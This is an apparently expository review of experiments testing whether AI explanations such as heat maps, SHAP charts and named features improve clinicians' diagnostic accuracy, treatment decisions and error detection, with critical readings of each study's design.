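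Natali and colleagues (2023) also found no improvement in diagnostic accuracy when they added colour-coded heat maps to AI predictions for 16 orthopaedists, according to Ud Din and colleagues' review of studies of explanations in medical imaging.

### Naming the feature on a mole

An explanation can also state what the model found. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, built a system that distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles. It explains its predictions by naming characteristics that dermatologists use to tell the two apart and marking where on the image it found them. With these explanations, clinicians were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more than when they saw predictions alone. Their accuracy was slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant.

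A second experiment did find a significant gain. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2024) had 76 dermatologists diagnose 16 images each, half of them melanomas, with the AI's predictions. At least two weeks later, they diagnosed the same images in the same order, this time with explanations as well. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles, rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013), or a little under half an image per dermatologist. With explanations, 34 dermatologists did better, 20 did worse and 22 did the same.

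The researchers suggest several reasons why this experiment found a significant gain and the earlier one did not. The newer system showed only its most confident explanation, whereas the older one showed all of them, including doubtful ones. The newer classifier was also more accurate, and participants only had to give a diagnosis, without rating their confidence and trust. The difference in significance could also be due to chance, since both experiments found higher accuracy with explanations and may have measured the same small effect.

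The main weakness is again the order of the sessions. The researchers argue that dermatologists are poor at recognising medical images they have seen before, so the first session should not have affected the second. But practice can help even when dermatologists don't remember the images, and a control group that saw the prediction alone in both sessions would have measured this effect. The experiment also used only 48 images, divided into three sets, and the statistical test accounted for variation among dermatologists but not among images.

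Some of the gain may also come from dermatologists agreeing with the AI more often. Among the 753 cases with eye-tracking data in both sessions, they disagreed with the AI in 109 cases without explanations and 95 with them. The AI's balanced accuracy on the researchers' internal test images was 86.5%, higher than the dermatologists' average, so agreeing with it more often would tend to raise their scores.

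The eye-tracking data suggest that dermatologists paid some attention to the explanations. When they agreed with the AI, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 points per image without explanations and 16.7 with them. When they disagreed, the averages were 19.6 and 22.7. The display with explanations had more to look at, so these figures can't show whether the dermatologists examined the mole itself more carefully.

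### When explanations add detail and time

Rezaeian and colleagues (2025) found that 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer from images were less accurate with more detailed explanations than with the simplest version, which gave only the AI's output. Ud Din and colleagues report that the explanations progressed from the AI's confidence score to a map of the tumour's location, and then to an enhanced map with confidence information. The clinicians also found the detailed versions harder to understand, and their trust did not change significantly.

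The review rates this study as one of the few in the field with a low risk of bias, and the result is a good reason to doubt that more detail is always better. But the review does not give the size of the drop in accuracy, and it calls the outcome diagnostic accuracy in some places and diagnostic agreement in another.

*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to support detailed explanations. The study involved eight professional sleep scorers, who mark arousals, brief disturbances of sleep that show up in brain-wave recordings and help doctors diagnose disorders such as sleep apnoea. The AI suggested where arousals began. In some conditions it gave no explanation, and in others it showed which signals had influenced each suggestion, along with its confidence and decision threshold. The scorers either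 had the AI's suggestions from the start or used them to check their own finished work.

Kraft and colleagues report that explanations improved performance by about 30% when scorers used the AI as a check. That figure comes from the F1 scores in the table. F1 penalises both missed arousals and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Condition | AI alone (F1) | Scorers with AI (F1) | Scorers' score as a share of the AI's | Median time |
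|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, no explanation | 0.74 | 0.58 | 78% | 18 min |
| From the start, with explanation | 0.64 | 0.54 | 84% | 36 min |
| As a check, no explanation | 0.75 | 0.52 | 69% | 38 min |
| As a check, with explanation | 0.66 | 0.59 | 90% | 66 min |

The 30% is the increase from 69% to 90% in the fourth column. The scorers' own F1 rose by only about 13%, from 0.52 to 0.59. When they had the AI from the start, their F1 was lower with explanations than without. The ratio is higher with explanations in both cases because the AI itself did worse on the recordings that came with explanations.

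Kraft and colleagues used the ratio to adjust for differences between recordings, since each condition used a different patient's overnight recording. But all eight scorers saw the same recording in the same condition, so no adjustment can fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the recording. The researchers also caution that a high ratio shows only that scorers stayed close to the AI's suggestions, which may not have made their scoring more accurate.

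The results also depend on which annotations count as correct. The figures in the table use the same hospital annotations that the researchers used to train the AI, so anyone who follows the AI will move closer to them. Kraft and colleagues also built a second standard by combining the judgments of several scorers. By that standard, the scorers' average F1 was 0.57 both before and after they checked their work with the AI, because they found more of the true arousals but also marked more false ones. This comparison combines the conditions with and without explanations, so it can't show what the explanations added, but it does show that scorers could move closer to the AI without becoming more accurate.

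The scorers much preferred the version with explanations. They rated their trust in it at 8.8 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the version without. Scoring took roughly twice as long with explanations, partly because the study required the scorers to engage with them. The scorers sped up as they became familiar with the explanations.

### How the prediction's benefit is credited to the explanation

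These results seem to conflict with the tally in the 2026 review. Ud Din and colleagues found 34 imaging studies that directly measured clinicians' decisions or accuracy, and counted 23 (68%) as positive. Six had mixed results, four found no effect and one found a negative effect.

The choice of baseline largely explains the conflict. For this category, the review accepted comparisons with either no explanation or no AI at all, so a study could count as positive if doctors with a prediction and an explanation did better than doctors with neither. The tally of 23 doesn't separate the two kinds of study. Fewer than 23 experiments must have shown that an explanation improved on the prediction alone, because the tally includes the neurosurgeons' experiment, which did not show this.

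The review cites that experiment for the rise in accuracy from 82.5% to 88.5%. The neurosurgeons gained 5.2 of those 6.0 points before they saw any heat map, and the review correctly notes elsewhere that the heat map added no significant improvement. If Jin and colleagues had compared only unaided diagnosis with diagnosis using both the prediction and the heat map, they would have found a significant benefit (p = 0.0004) but could not have known that nearly all of it came from the prediction. The study of anaesthetists by Lundberg and colleagues did not test the prediction without an explanation, so it could not separate the two effects.

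The review's main text explicitly describes only four of the studies that measured accuracy as comparing explanations with an AI's answer alone. Three of these, the experiments with neurosurgeons, orthopaedists and breast images, found no gain from explanations. In the fourth, Cabitza and colleagues (2025) found that ten clinicians were more accurate when shown evidence both for and against a diagnosis than when shown a standard single prediction. However, showing evidence for both sides also changes the advice itself, so the gain may not come from learning why the model made its prediction.

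The evidence behind the tally also has other weaknesses. Of the 51 studies in the review, 33 (65%) had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers judged about 60% to have a high risk of bias. Two of the positive results on accuracy came from before-and-after studies with nine and four clinicians. A study this small is likely to find a significant effect only if it happens to overestimate the benefit, and researchers may be less inclined to publish a small study that finds no effect.

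### Who benefits, and from what kind of explanation?

A common suggestion is that explanations help less expert readers most. The main evidence is an experiment by Gaube and colleagues (2023), in which physicians reviewed X-rays with annotations marking the relevant area. According to Nicolson and colleagues, physicians who were not experts at the task could benefit from the explanations, while the experts did not improve significantly. This makes sense because a mark on an X-ray can show an inexperienced reader where to look, while a radiologist would probably have looked there anyway.

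Other studies don't show the same pattern. Among 61 of the dermatologists in the eye-tracking experiment, experience was almost uncorrelated with the gain from explanations (−0.08). Experience didn't predict who would benefit in the ultrasound study either, though a study of ten people could only have detected a very strong relationship. Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment by Cabitza and colleagues (2024) in which 16 clinicians saw similar past cases and the specialists benefited most.

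A significant gain among novices and a non-significant one among experts doesn't establish that the two groups differ. The expert group may have been smaller, or already so accurate that it had little room to improve. Less expert readers also tend to gain more from the prediction itself. In the brain tumour experiment, residents and fellows improved more with AI than senior neurosurgeons did. Without a prediction-only group, researchers could easily mistake that difference for a benefit of explanations.

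A second suggestion is that explanations help when they point to something the clinician can check. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a particular feature, and sees its outline, can look there and decide whether the feature is present. A heat map on a brain scan gives a neurosurgeon nothing so specific to confirm or reject. This would explain why the second melanoma experiment found a gain and the brain tumour experiment did not. The suggestion also fits a chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues (2024), in which some of the advice was wrong. According to Kraft and colleagues, radiologists in that experiment did better with explanations based on features of the image than with comparisons to prototypes.

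Studies of prostate MRI show a similar contrast. Ud Din and colleagues report that ten radiologists did not detect lesions more accurately with heat maps and related methods. They also report that radiologists in a companion study complained that such maps marked the wrong places. In another experiment, seven radiologists scored lesions more accurately when they used an interactive system that explained its output in terms of clinical concepts. But these experiments had different designs and very few participants. The heat maps may also have failed because they were inaccurate, in which case more accurate ones might have helped.

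The review also concludes that explanations based on examples or clinical concepts have a more robust effect on decisions than heat maps do, but its evidence for this is thin. The largest study of example-based explanations, by Mertes and colleagues (2022), had 118 participants, none of them medical experts. The review reports its results for understanding, trust and satisfaction, but not whether the explanations made participants more accurate than a prediction alone. The ultrasound study, which is not in the review, also used example-based explanations, and several clinicians found them confusing. One complained that the highlighted box sometimes showed the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the new image was in a different position. Clinicians can easily check a comparison with past cases only if they can see what the images have in common.

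Checkable explanations may therefore work better, but the evidence comes mostly from comparing experiments that used different diseases, models and readers. Researchers could test this directly by showing the same predictions to three groups of dermatologists, one with heat maps, one with named features and one with no explanation. Including both trainees and specialists in each group would also test the effect of expertise.

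## Do explanations change treatment and triage decisions?

In two experiments with intensive-care doctors, adding a list of contributing factors to AI advice did not change how far the doctors followed it. In a third experiment, on ordering blood before surgery, a written clinical justification led doctors to follow the advice more closely, which helps patients only if the advice is good. Treatment decisions are harder to score than diagnoses. A biopsy can show whether a mole was a melanoma, but no test can show how much fluid a patient with falling blood pressure should have had. Researchers therefore often measure how much advice changes a decision, which doesn't show whether the decision improved.

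### Drug doses in intensive care

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explaining an AI's advice changes how doctors treat sepsis. Doctors keep a septic patient's blood pressure up with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. After decades of research, they still disagree about how much of each to give. The advice came from AI Clinician, a system built from the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients with sepsis. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups and suggests doses for that group.

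Eighty-six intensive-care doctors each chose both doses for 16 patients, the first four for practice. They saw only the clinical data for some patients, and for others they also saw the range of doses other doctors had given similar patients, the AI's suggested doses, or the AI's doses with an explanation. Different doctors saw the same patient with different displays, so the researchers could compare their prescriptions. The table shows how far each display moved the average dose, in either direction, from the average with clinical data alone.

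| Added information | Shift in fluid (ml per hour) | p | Shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.872 | 0.04 | 0.201 |
| AI's doses | 90 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| AI's doses and explanation | 85 | 0.007 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

The AI's advice changed doctors' prescriptions for both drugs, but adding an explanation showed no further effect. Doctors spent an average of 83 seconds on each patient with the explanation and 79 seconds without it, so most of them probably only glanced at it. The published results compare each display with the clinical data alone and give no confidence interval for the difference between AI advice with and without an explanation, so the explanation could still have had a modest effect in either direction.

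The explanation was also weak. It listed the five features on which the patient was most typical of the assigned group. This helps explain why the system put the patient in that group, but not why patients in the group should get a particular dose. Several doctors commented that the listed features did not seem physiologically plausible. The researchers call this a basic form of explanation, and a better one might have had more influence.

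Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5 (2.22 for trainees and 1.97 for consultants). Neither these ratings nor the doctors' general attitudes to AI correlated with how closely they had followed the explained advice when prescribing.

The doctors' prescriptions also differed more from one another when the suggested dose was higher than doctors usually chose, and less when it was lower. This happened whether the suggestion came from other doctors or from the AI, with or without an explanation. Perhaps some doctors accept a higher dose while others refuse it.

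An average shift can hide such differences between doctors, as well as a mixed response from one doctor. Sivaraman, Bukowski and Kahn (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, watched 24 intensive-care clinicians use AI recommendations for sepsis on real cases. Explanations generally raised the clinicians' confidence in the AI, but they often followed one part of a recommendation and rejected or postponed another, which the researchers call negotiation. For example, a doctor might start the vasopressor now but delay the fluid until the next blood test.

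### Who gets an intensive-care bed

*The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 32 doctors in Vienna during the COVID-19 pandemic. Each doctor had four hours to assess 59 critically ill patients from their records. For each patient, the doctor estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw an AI's estimate, and revised their own. They then chose between intensive care and palliative care, assuming that beds were short.

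Both systems showed the doctors the same predetermined estimate, taken from an existing risk score for COVID-19, although the doctors believed they were using two AI systems, only one of which explained its predictions. The "explaining" system added a chart of influential factors, but some of the factors were fictional and all the values were random, so the chart was closer to a placebo than to a real explanation.

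The chart made no significant difference to the doctors' estimates. Their median weight of advice, the fraction of the distance to the AI's estimate that they moved, was 0.35 without the chart and 0.31 with it (p = 0.115). In 30% of cases they did not change their estimates at all. Yet months later, when the researchers asked the doctors how much they had trusted each system, their answers differed. Those who remembered gave a median rating of 4 out of 10 to the system without the chart and 7 to the one with it, whose reasons were partly invented.

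Some doctors questioned the factors on the chart, so a genuine explanation might have persuaded them more. The experiment mainly shows that merely showing reasons did not increase reliance, even among tired people under time pressure.

The advice typically moved an estimate by about 4 percentage points. How much that affects admission depends on the doctor's initial estimate. According to the researchers' statistical model, doctors had a 5% chance of admitting a patient whose chance of survival they estimated at 30%, a 50% chance at 51%, and a 95% chance at 71%. In that model, raising an estimate from 51% to 55% would raise the chance of admission from 50% to about 64%. Raising it from 80% to 84% would barely change the chance of admission, because the doctor would very likely admit the patient anyway. The published analysis doesn't compare admissions with and without the chart.

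### Ordering blood before surgery

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) describes an experiment in which a different kind of explanation did change decisions. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They made each decision once on their own and again after seeing the AI's advice. Each doctor saw six cases with each of three displays: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a written clinical interpretation. The researchers varied the order of the displays.

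| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Doctors accepted the advice most when it came with the clinical text. Senior doctors' average weight of advice rose the most, from 0.34 with the result alone to 0.73 with the clinical text. Among doctors in surgical departments it rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a change that could be due to chance. Trust, satisfaction and usability correlated with acceptance, whereas the usefulness ratings in the sepsis experiment did not.

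As the drug-dose example showed, a higher weight of advice can make a decision better or worse. When the advice in an experiment is always correct, moving towards it always improves the decision, and a doctor who accepted all of it without reading it would get a perfect score. Such an experiment can show that an explanation overcomes unhelpful scepticism, but it can't show whether the explanation improved doctors' judgment or only persuaded them. Telling these apart requires some cases with bad advice. Nagendran and colleagues note that in an earlier study of antidepressants, explanations did not protect clinicians from deliberately poor recommendations.

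The clinical text may also have persuaded doctors by giving a medical argument for the advice, such as how a patient's blood count relates to the planned operation. A doctor could find that argument convincing whether or not it reflects the model's calculation. No group saw the text without the SHAP chart, so the experiment doesn't show whether the chart was needed.

### Insulin doses and faulty explanations

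Some treatment experiments have a standard to compare decisions with. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026), three specialists agreed on insulin doses for 40 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Eight clinicians then chose doses for the same patients three times, at least a week apart. They worked alone the first time, with the model's dose the second time, and with the dose and an explanation the third time.

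| | Average difference from specialists' dose | Confidence (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 1.14 units | 7.18 |
| With the model's dose | 1.01 units | 7.79 |
| With the dose and explanation | 0.89 units | 8.49 |

Seeing the model's dose reduced clinicians' error by 0.13 units, and adding the explanation reduced it by a further 0.12. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, but the total improvement over their unaided doses was. He and colleagues stress that clinicians improved significantly only when they had the explanation, and suggest that in some situations a model may not work without explanations. The figures don't support that, because the model's dose reduced the error about as much as the explanation did. Clinicians also saw the explanation on their third attempt at the same patients, so practice may account for some of the second reduction.

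The four junior clinicians gained most in accuracy, while the four senior ones mainly became more confident. Greater confidence with little change in accuracy has a drawback, since a more confident doctor may be less inclined to check a doubtful dose.

A different concern is that, after specialists reviewed early versions, the researchers added constraints to make the explanations agree with medical knowledge. In one case, hospital staff had cut a patient's lunchtime insulin from 6 units to 3 the day before, and the patient's blood sugar after lunch had risen from 11.7 to 14.8 mmol/L. The first explanation showed this combination lowering the recommended dose, which makes no medical sense. After the researchers added a constraint, the explanation showed it raising the dose.

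The constraints change the calculation of the explanation but not of the dose. If rising blood sugar really did push the model toward a lower insulin dose, the first explanation revealed a fault that the corrected one hid. Specialists judged 74.3% of the items in the final explanations fully correct, up from 52.5%. The explanations became more plausible, but they could also have become less faithful to the model.

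The researchers also tested deliberately faulty explanations in ten cases, without the clinicians' knowledge. They kept the model's dose but shuffled the contributions among the features, and specialists checked that the resulting explanations made no medical sense. Sound explanations had improved a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. With the faulty ones, this benefit shrank and in some cases became a harm, especially for junior clinicians.

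So the content of the explanation seems to have mattered here, unlike in the fraud experiment with sham explanations. But a combined score can fall because clinicians chose worse doses or because they felt less sure of good ones, and these affect patients very differently. Doubt is also a reasonable response to a nonsensical explanation. It was unhelpful in this test only because the researchers had corrupted the explanation without changing the dose.

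### A better prognosis and the same decision

An experiment with cancer doctors shows that clinicians' beliefs can change substantially while their decisions stay the same. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues (2025) asked 51 oncologists in the United States about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The oncologists estimated how long each patient would live. They also said whether they would refer the patient to palliative care, which relieves symptoms and supports the family, and whether they would discuss advance care planning, meaning the treatment the patient would want as the illness progressed. They then saw a survival estimate from a hypothetical algorithm, without any explanation, and answered again.

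With the algorithm's help, the share of the oncologists' prognostic estimates that fell within a third of the reference value rose from 55% to 76%. It reached 88% when the algorithm both gave a range in months and compared the patient with the doctor's other patients. But the oncologists made 153 recommendations each on care planning and palliative care, and the algorithm changed only about two on care planning and one on palliative care.

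For the patient with the worst prognosis, 98% of the oncologists already recommended care planning and 94% palliative care, which left almost no room for an increase. For the patient with the best prognosis, the figures were 65% and 43%, and they also changed little. Guidelines recommend both services for all three patients, so a more accurate survival estimate was not a strong reason to change an answer. The oncologists had also answered the same questions moments earlier and may have wanted to stay consistent.

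Parikh and colleagues suggest that predictions might have more influence if they came with explanations, but their experiment can't test this. Disbelief does not seem to have been the main obstacle, since the oncologists trusted the algorithm enough to revise their estimates. An explanation that only made them trust it more would probably have changed few referrals. A prompt to refer every patient with advanced lung cancer might have changed more, and it would not need a prediction.

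### Why a reason for a risk is not a way to lower it

A list of contributions doesn't even show how the model's prediction would respond if a feature changed, though a clinician who wants to act on the explanation may read it as a list of things to fix. In the sepsis example, the woman's age of 41 contributed −2 percentage points because she is younger than most patients in the reference group. Another ten years would presumably raise her predicted risk. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that published papers have made this kind of mistake, by stating that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the size of its contribution. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) reports that four participants in a user study made a similar mistake, taking the sign and size of a contribution as evidence of the direction in which to change the feature.

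An explanation can correctly show how a model's prediction would change without showing how the patient's condition would change. For example, if a sepsis model counts fever towards the risk, giving paracetamol would lower the patient's temperature and the predicted risk, perhaps to below the alert threshold, without treating the infection. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), which uses a doctor as its example, lists the belief that SHAP values reveal real-world causes as a common misreading. A causal claim needs separate evidence, such as a trial of the treatment or a defensible causal model.

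*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts the best-known example of the problem. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others at home. One of the models learned simple rules, including one that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

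The pattern in the data was real. Hospitals had usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that fewer of them died. Sending these patients home because of their low scores would have denied them that treatment.

The researchers knew enough medicine to be suspicious of the rule that asthma lowered risk, and they concluded that their neural networks had surely learned it too. On one dataset, the networks were much more accurate than logistic regression, a standard statistical model (an area under the curve of 0.86 against 0.77). The researchers still decided not to use the networks on patients, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns they contained. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma rule, but the researchers could correct that by changing a single weight.

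Caruana and colleagues later trained a newer kind of readable model on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the same project. Asthma again appeared protective, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, possibly for the same reason. In this model, each feature has its own graph, which an expert can delete or redraw. Doing so changes the prediction, whereas the constraints in the insulin study changed only the explanation.

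The asthma example is good evidence that developers should inspect a model before anyone uses it, but weaker evidence for showing an explanation with every prediction. Researchers caught the error while studying the whole model without time pressure. A doctor with one patient and a list of ten factors might not have noticed it.

Whether the asthma pattern is an error also depends on how the model is used. In a later talk, Caruana (2022) described the unrepaired model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer presumably wants to know what will happen to patients who receive the usual care, while a doctor deciding whether to admit someone needs to know what would happen without that care.

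### Explanations that look actionable

Clinicians often like explanations that seem to tell them what to do. In *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026), ten cardiologists and internal medicine physicians rated several forms of explanation for a model's predictions. One form was a counterfactual statement, for example that reducing cholesterol by 40 mg/dL would decrease the patient's risk by 15%. The doctors rated these statements 4.2 out of 5 on average, and one praised them as actionable guidance for counselling patients.

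Such a counterfactual statement means only that the model would give a lower score to a similar patient with lower cholesterol. A patient who hears it will take it as a promise about treatment. Trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs can show how much the treatment reduces risk, but a counterfactual from a prediction model can't. The doctors rated how useful the statement looked but made no treatment decisions, so their rating doesn't show whether it would affect those decisions.

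An explanation can also appeal to clinicians because it matches what they already believe. In the interviews for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, one cardiovascular clinician approved of a SHAP chart because it ranked a blood marker of heart strain highest, as the clinician would have guessed. Such a chart may reassure a doctor who already agrees with the model's prediction, but it gives little reason to change treatment.

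In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025), ten Italian clinicians each reviewed ten COVID-19 patients, with predictions of whether each patient needed to be in hospital. For each patient, they rated how much three kinds of explanation helped them make a proper decision, and SHAP scored highest. On average, the clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted 72% of the wrong ones.

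That figure probably overstates the harm. The study counted a prediction as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic. Two clinicians who thought aloud as they worked seemed to find the wrongly predicted cases harder, so many of those cases may have been borderline. The clinicians also gave no answer of their own before they saw the predictions, and no group saw the predictions without explanations, so they might have agreed just as often without them.

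## Do explanations help clinicians notice when the model is wrong?

Experiments so far have found little evidence that explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors. In the most direct test, a deliberately biased model lowered clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points when they saw only its predictions, and by 9.1 points when they also saw heat maps highlighting irrelevant parts of the X-ray. Clinicians do reject some bad advice, but probably because the advice itself looks wrong to them.

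### The safety argument

People often argue that explanations make a model safer to use. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) describes the theory that a person who knows why an AI made a suggestion can "debug" it and decide whether to follow it.

Suppose a model has learned to predict pneumonia for almost anyone aged 80 or over. It gives a high pneumonia score to an 84-year-old man who actually has heart failure. The heat map highlights his thin bones rather than his lungs, so his doctor ignores the score and treats his heart. For this to work, three things have to be true:

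1. The wrong prediction rests on a visibly wrong reason.
2. The explanation shows that reason.
3. The clinician recognises that the reason is wrong and overrides the prediction.

Many wrong predictions come with explanations that look reasonable. For example, a heat map can cover a brain tumour exactly even when the model predicts the wrong grade. That may be why neurosurgeons who had made the same mistake as the model rarely corrected it after seeing a heat map. An explanation can also list true and relevant facts but omit the decisive one, such as the seizure that raised the sepsis patient's lactate. And a strange reason, such as the asthma rule for pneumonia, doesn't always mean the prediction is wrong.

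The explanation may also fail to show the model's real reason. An unfaithful heat map could cover the man's lungs even though the model had used his bones. Developers can make this worse by tidying up explanations, as He and colleagues may have done when they constrained their insulin explanations to agree with medical knowledge. Rosenbacke (2024) reviewed ten studies in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians’ Trust* and notes that few reported whether the explanation method was valid. Many experiments with wrong advice can't test this because the researchers invented both the advice and the explanation, so there was no model whose reasons the explanation could misrepresent.

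### A biased model and an obvious heat map

Most of the evidence concerns the last step, in which the clinician recognises that the model's reason is bad and acts accordingly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this step in a 2023 *JAMA* experiment. In it, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

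According to the trade publication The Hospitalist, each clinician assessed two patients without AI, six with AI predictions and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had trained to be biased, including one that predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over.

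Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. The table shows the change in their accuracy from that baseline, in percentage points, according to The Hospitalist and the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

| | Prediction alone | Prediction and heat map | Added by the heat map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 | +1.5 |
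| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 | +2.2 |

The heat maps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased model, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Without heat maps, clinicians lost accuracy mainly by diagnosing conditions that the patients did not have, and the heat maps did little to prevent this.

The researchers had tried to make the bad reasons obvious. For the model biased by age, the heat map highlighted areas of low bone density. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected clinicians to notice when the model relied on irrelevant areas and to stop following it. The experiment therefore tested the safety argument under favourable conditions, and clinicians still followed the model. The published accounts don't show whether clinicians missed the problem or noticed it and accepted the prediction anyway. This matters because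 training might help people who misread a heat map, but not people who never look at it.

### Wrong advice on antidepressants

Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested several kinds of explanation with 220 US clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, who chose antidepressants for invented patients. Each clinician made five choices without advice and twelve with it, and the advice was wrong in four of the twelve. A wrong recommendation might be venlafaxine for a patient with heart disease caused by high blood pressure, although guidelines favour other drugs.

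The advice came alone or with one of three explanations. The placebo was only a statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes. The feature-based explanation listed four parts of the patient's history that contributed to the recommendation. The heuristic-based explanation gave relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia. Five experts had rated the drugs for each patient, and clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one.

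| What the clinicians saw | Average score, correct advice | Average score, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| With placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| With feature-based explanation | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| With heuristic-based explanation | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Clinicians averaged 0.357 without any advice and 0.298 with wrong advice alone. They scored significantly worse than with no advice only when wrong advice came with a feature-based explanation (p = 0.004). Jacobs and colleagues did not find a significant difference between that combination and wrong advice alone, so their results don't show that the feature list made wrong advice more dangerous. None of the explanations significantly protected clinicians from wrong advice.

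The feature list may not have helped clinicians much in catching errors because its contents were true. If the list mentions a patient's insomnia and a previous drug that failed, the psychiatrist can confirm both from the chart, but neither fact shows that the recommended drug is a poor choice for the patient's heart. A heuristic-based explanation gives a prescribing rule, and the psychiatrist can check the recommended drug against it. Clinicians did score highest with this type of explanation when the advice was wrong, though this could be due to chance.

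The clinicians also made little use of good advice. Always taking the top recommendation would have scored 0.667, but the clinicians averaged 0.356 with advice, almost the same as without it. The researchers labelled each recommendation as coming from a different model, so the clinicians could not learn how reliable any one model was.

### Boxes and example images on chest X-rays

The chest X-ray experiment by Prinster and colleagues compared two kinds of explanation among 132 radiologists and 88 physicians in internal or emergency medicine. Each participant read eight X-rays with simulated AI advice, which was right for six and wrong for two. Some saw a local explanation, a box around the area that supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a global explanation, which compared the X-ray with a typical example of the suggested diagnosis. Three radiologists had prepared both kinds.

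| | Local (box) | Global (example image) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses, advice right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses, advice wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Time spent on advice, advice right | 19.0 s | 22.7 s |
| Time spent on advice, advice wrong | 19.6 s | 23.5 s |

Boxes led to significantly more correct diagnoses when the advice was right, but made no significant difference when it was wrong. So the advantage of image-based explanations that Kraft and colleagues cite from this experiment is in accepting good advice, not in catching bad advice. Some participants received advice that a normal X-ray showed pneumonia. Of the 28 who saw that advice with a box, 6 gave the right answer, compared with 11 of the 28 who saw it with an example image. These groups are too small to show that the box was worse, but most physicians in both groups got the diagnosis wrong.

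Prinster and colleagues also measured "simple trust", which they define as how quickly a physician's diagnosis aligned with the advice. Simple trust was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes may encourage people to rely on advice without checking it. But the measure combines agreement with speed. When the advice was wrong, physicians were about equally accurate with both explanations, so the difference in simple trust in those cases may mostly reflect faster decisions. The physicians did not rate advice with boxes as significantly more useful.

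A hospital could still reasonably prefer boxes to example images. Even if boxes really are 2.5 points worse when the advice is wrong, their 7.5-point advantage when it is right outweighs this if the model is right more than a quarter of the time. Nobody in the experiment saw the advice without an explanation, so we can't tell whether either kind of explanation was better than none. The experiment also didn't test anyone reading the X-rays without advice, so some of the wrong answers may reflect difficult images rather than bad advice.

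### Does unfamiliarity with AI explain the failures?

Jabbour thinks a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. Someone who has never used a heat map might treat a bright patch over the bones as a harmless quirk. The Hospitalist also lists a related limitation of the experiment, which is that other clinicians might have understood the explanations better.

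There is only weak evidence that familiarity with machine learning would solve the problem, though unfamiliarity may well contribute to it. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug 34% of the time, compared with 5% for those who said they were extremely familiar. But the more familiar clinicians were not better at spotting errors. As familiarity rose, clinicians' scores tended to fall, while their confidence and their ratings of the advice's usefulness tended to rise.

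The 5% figure is also suspiciously low, because choosing at random among the 24 drugs the experts had rated would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Jacobs and colleagues recruited participants through social media over two days, and some of the people who claimed great familiarity may not have answered carefully.

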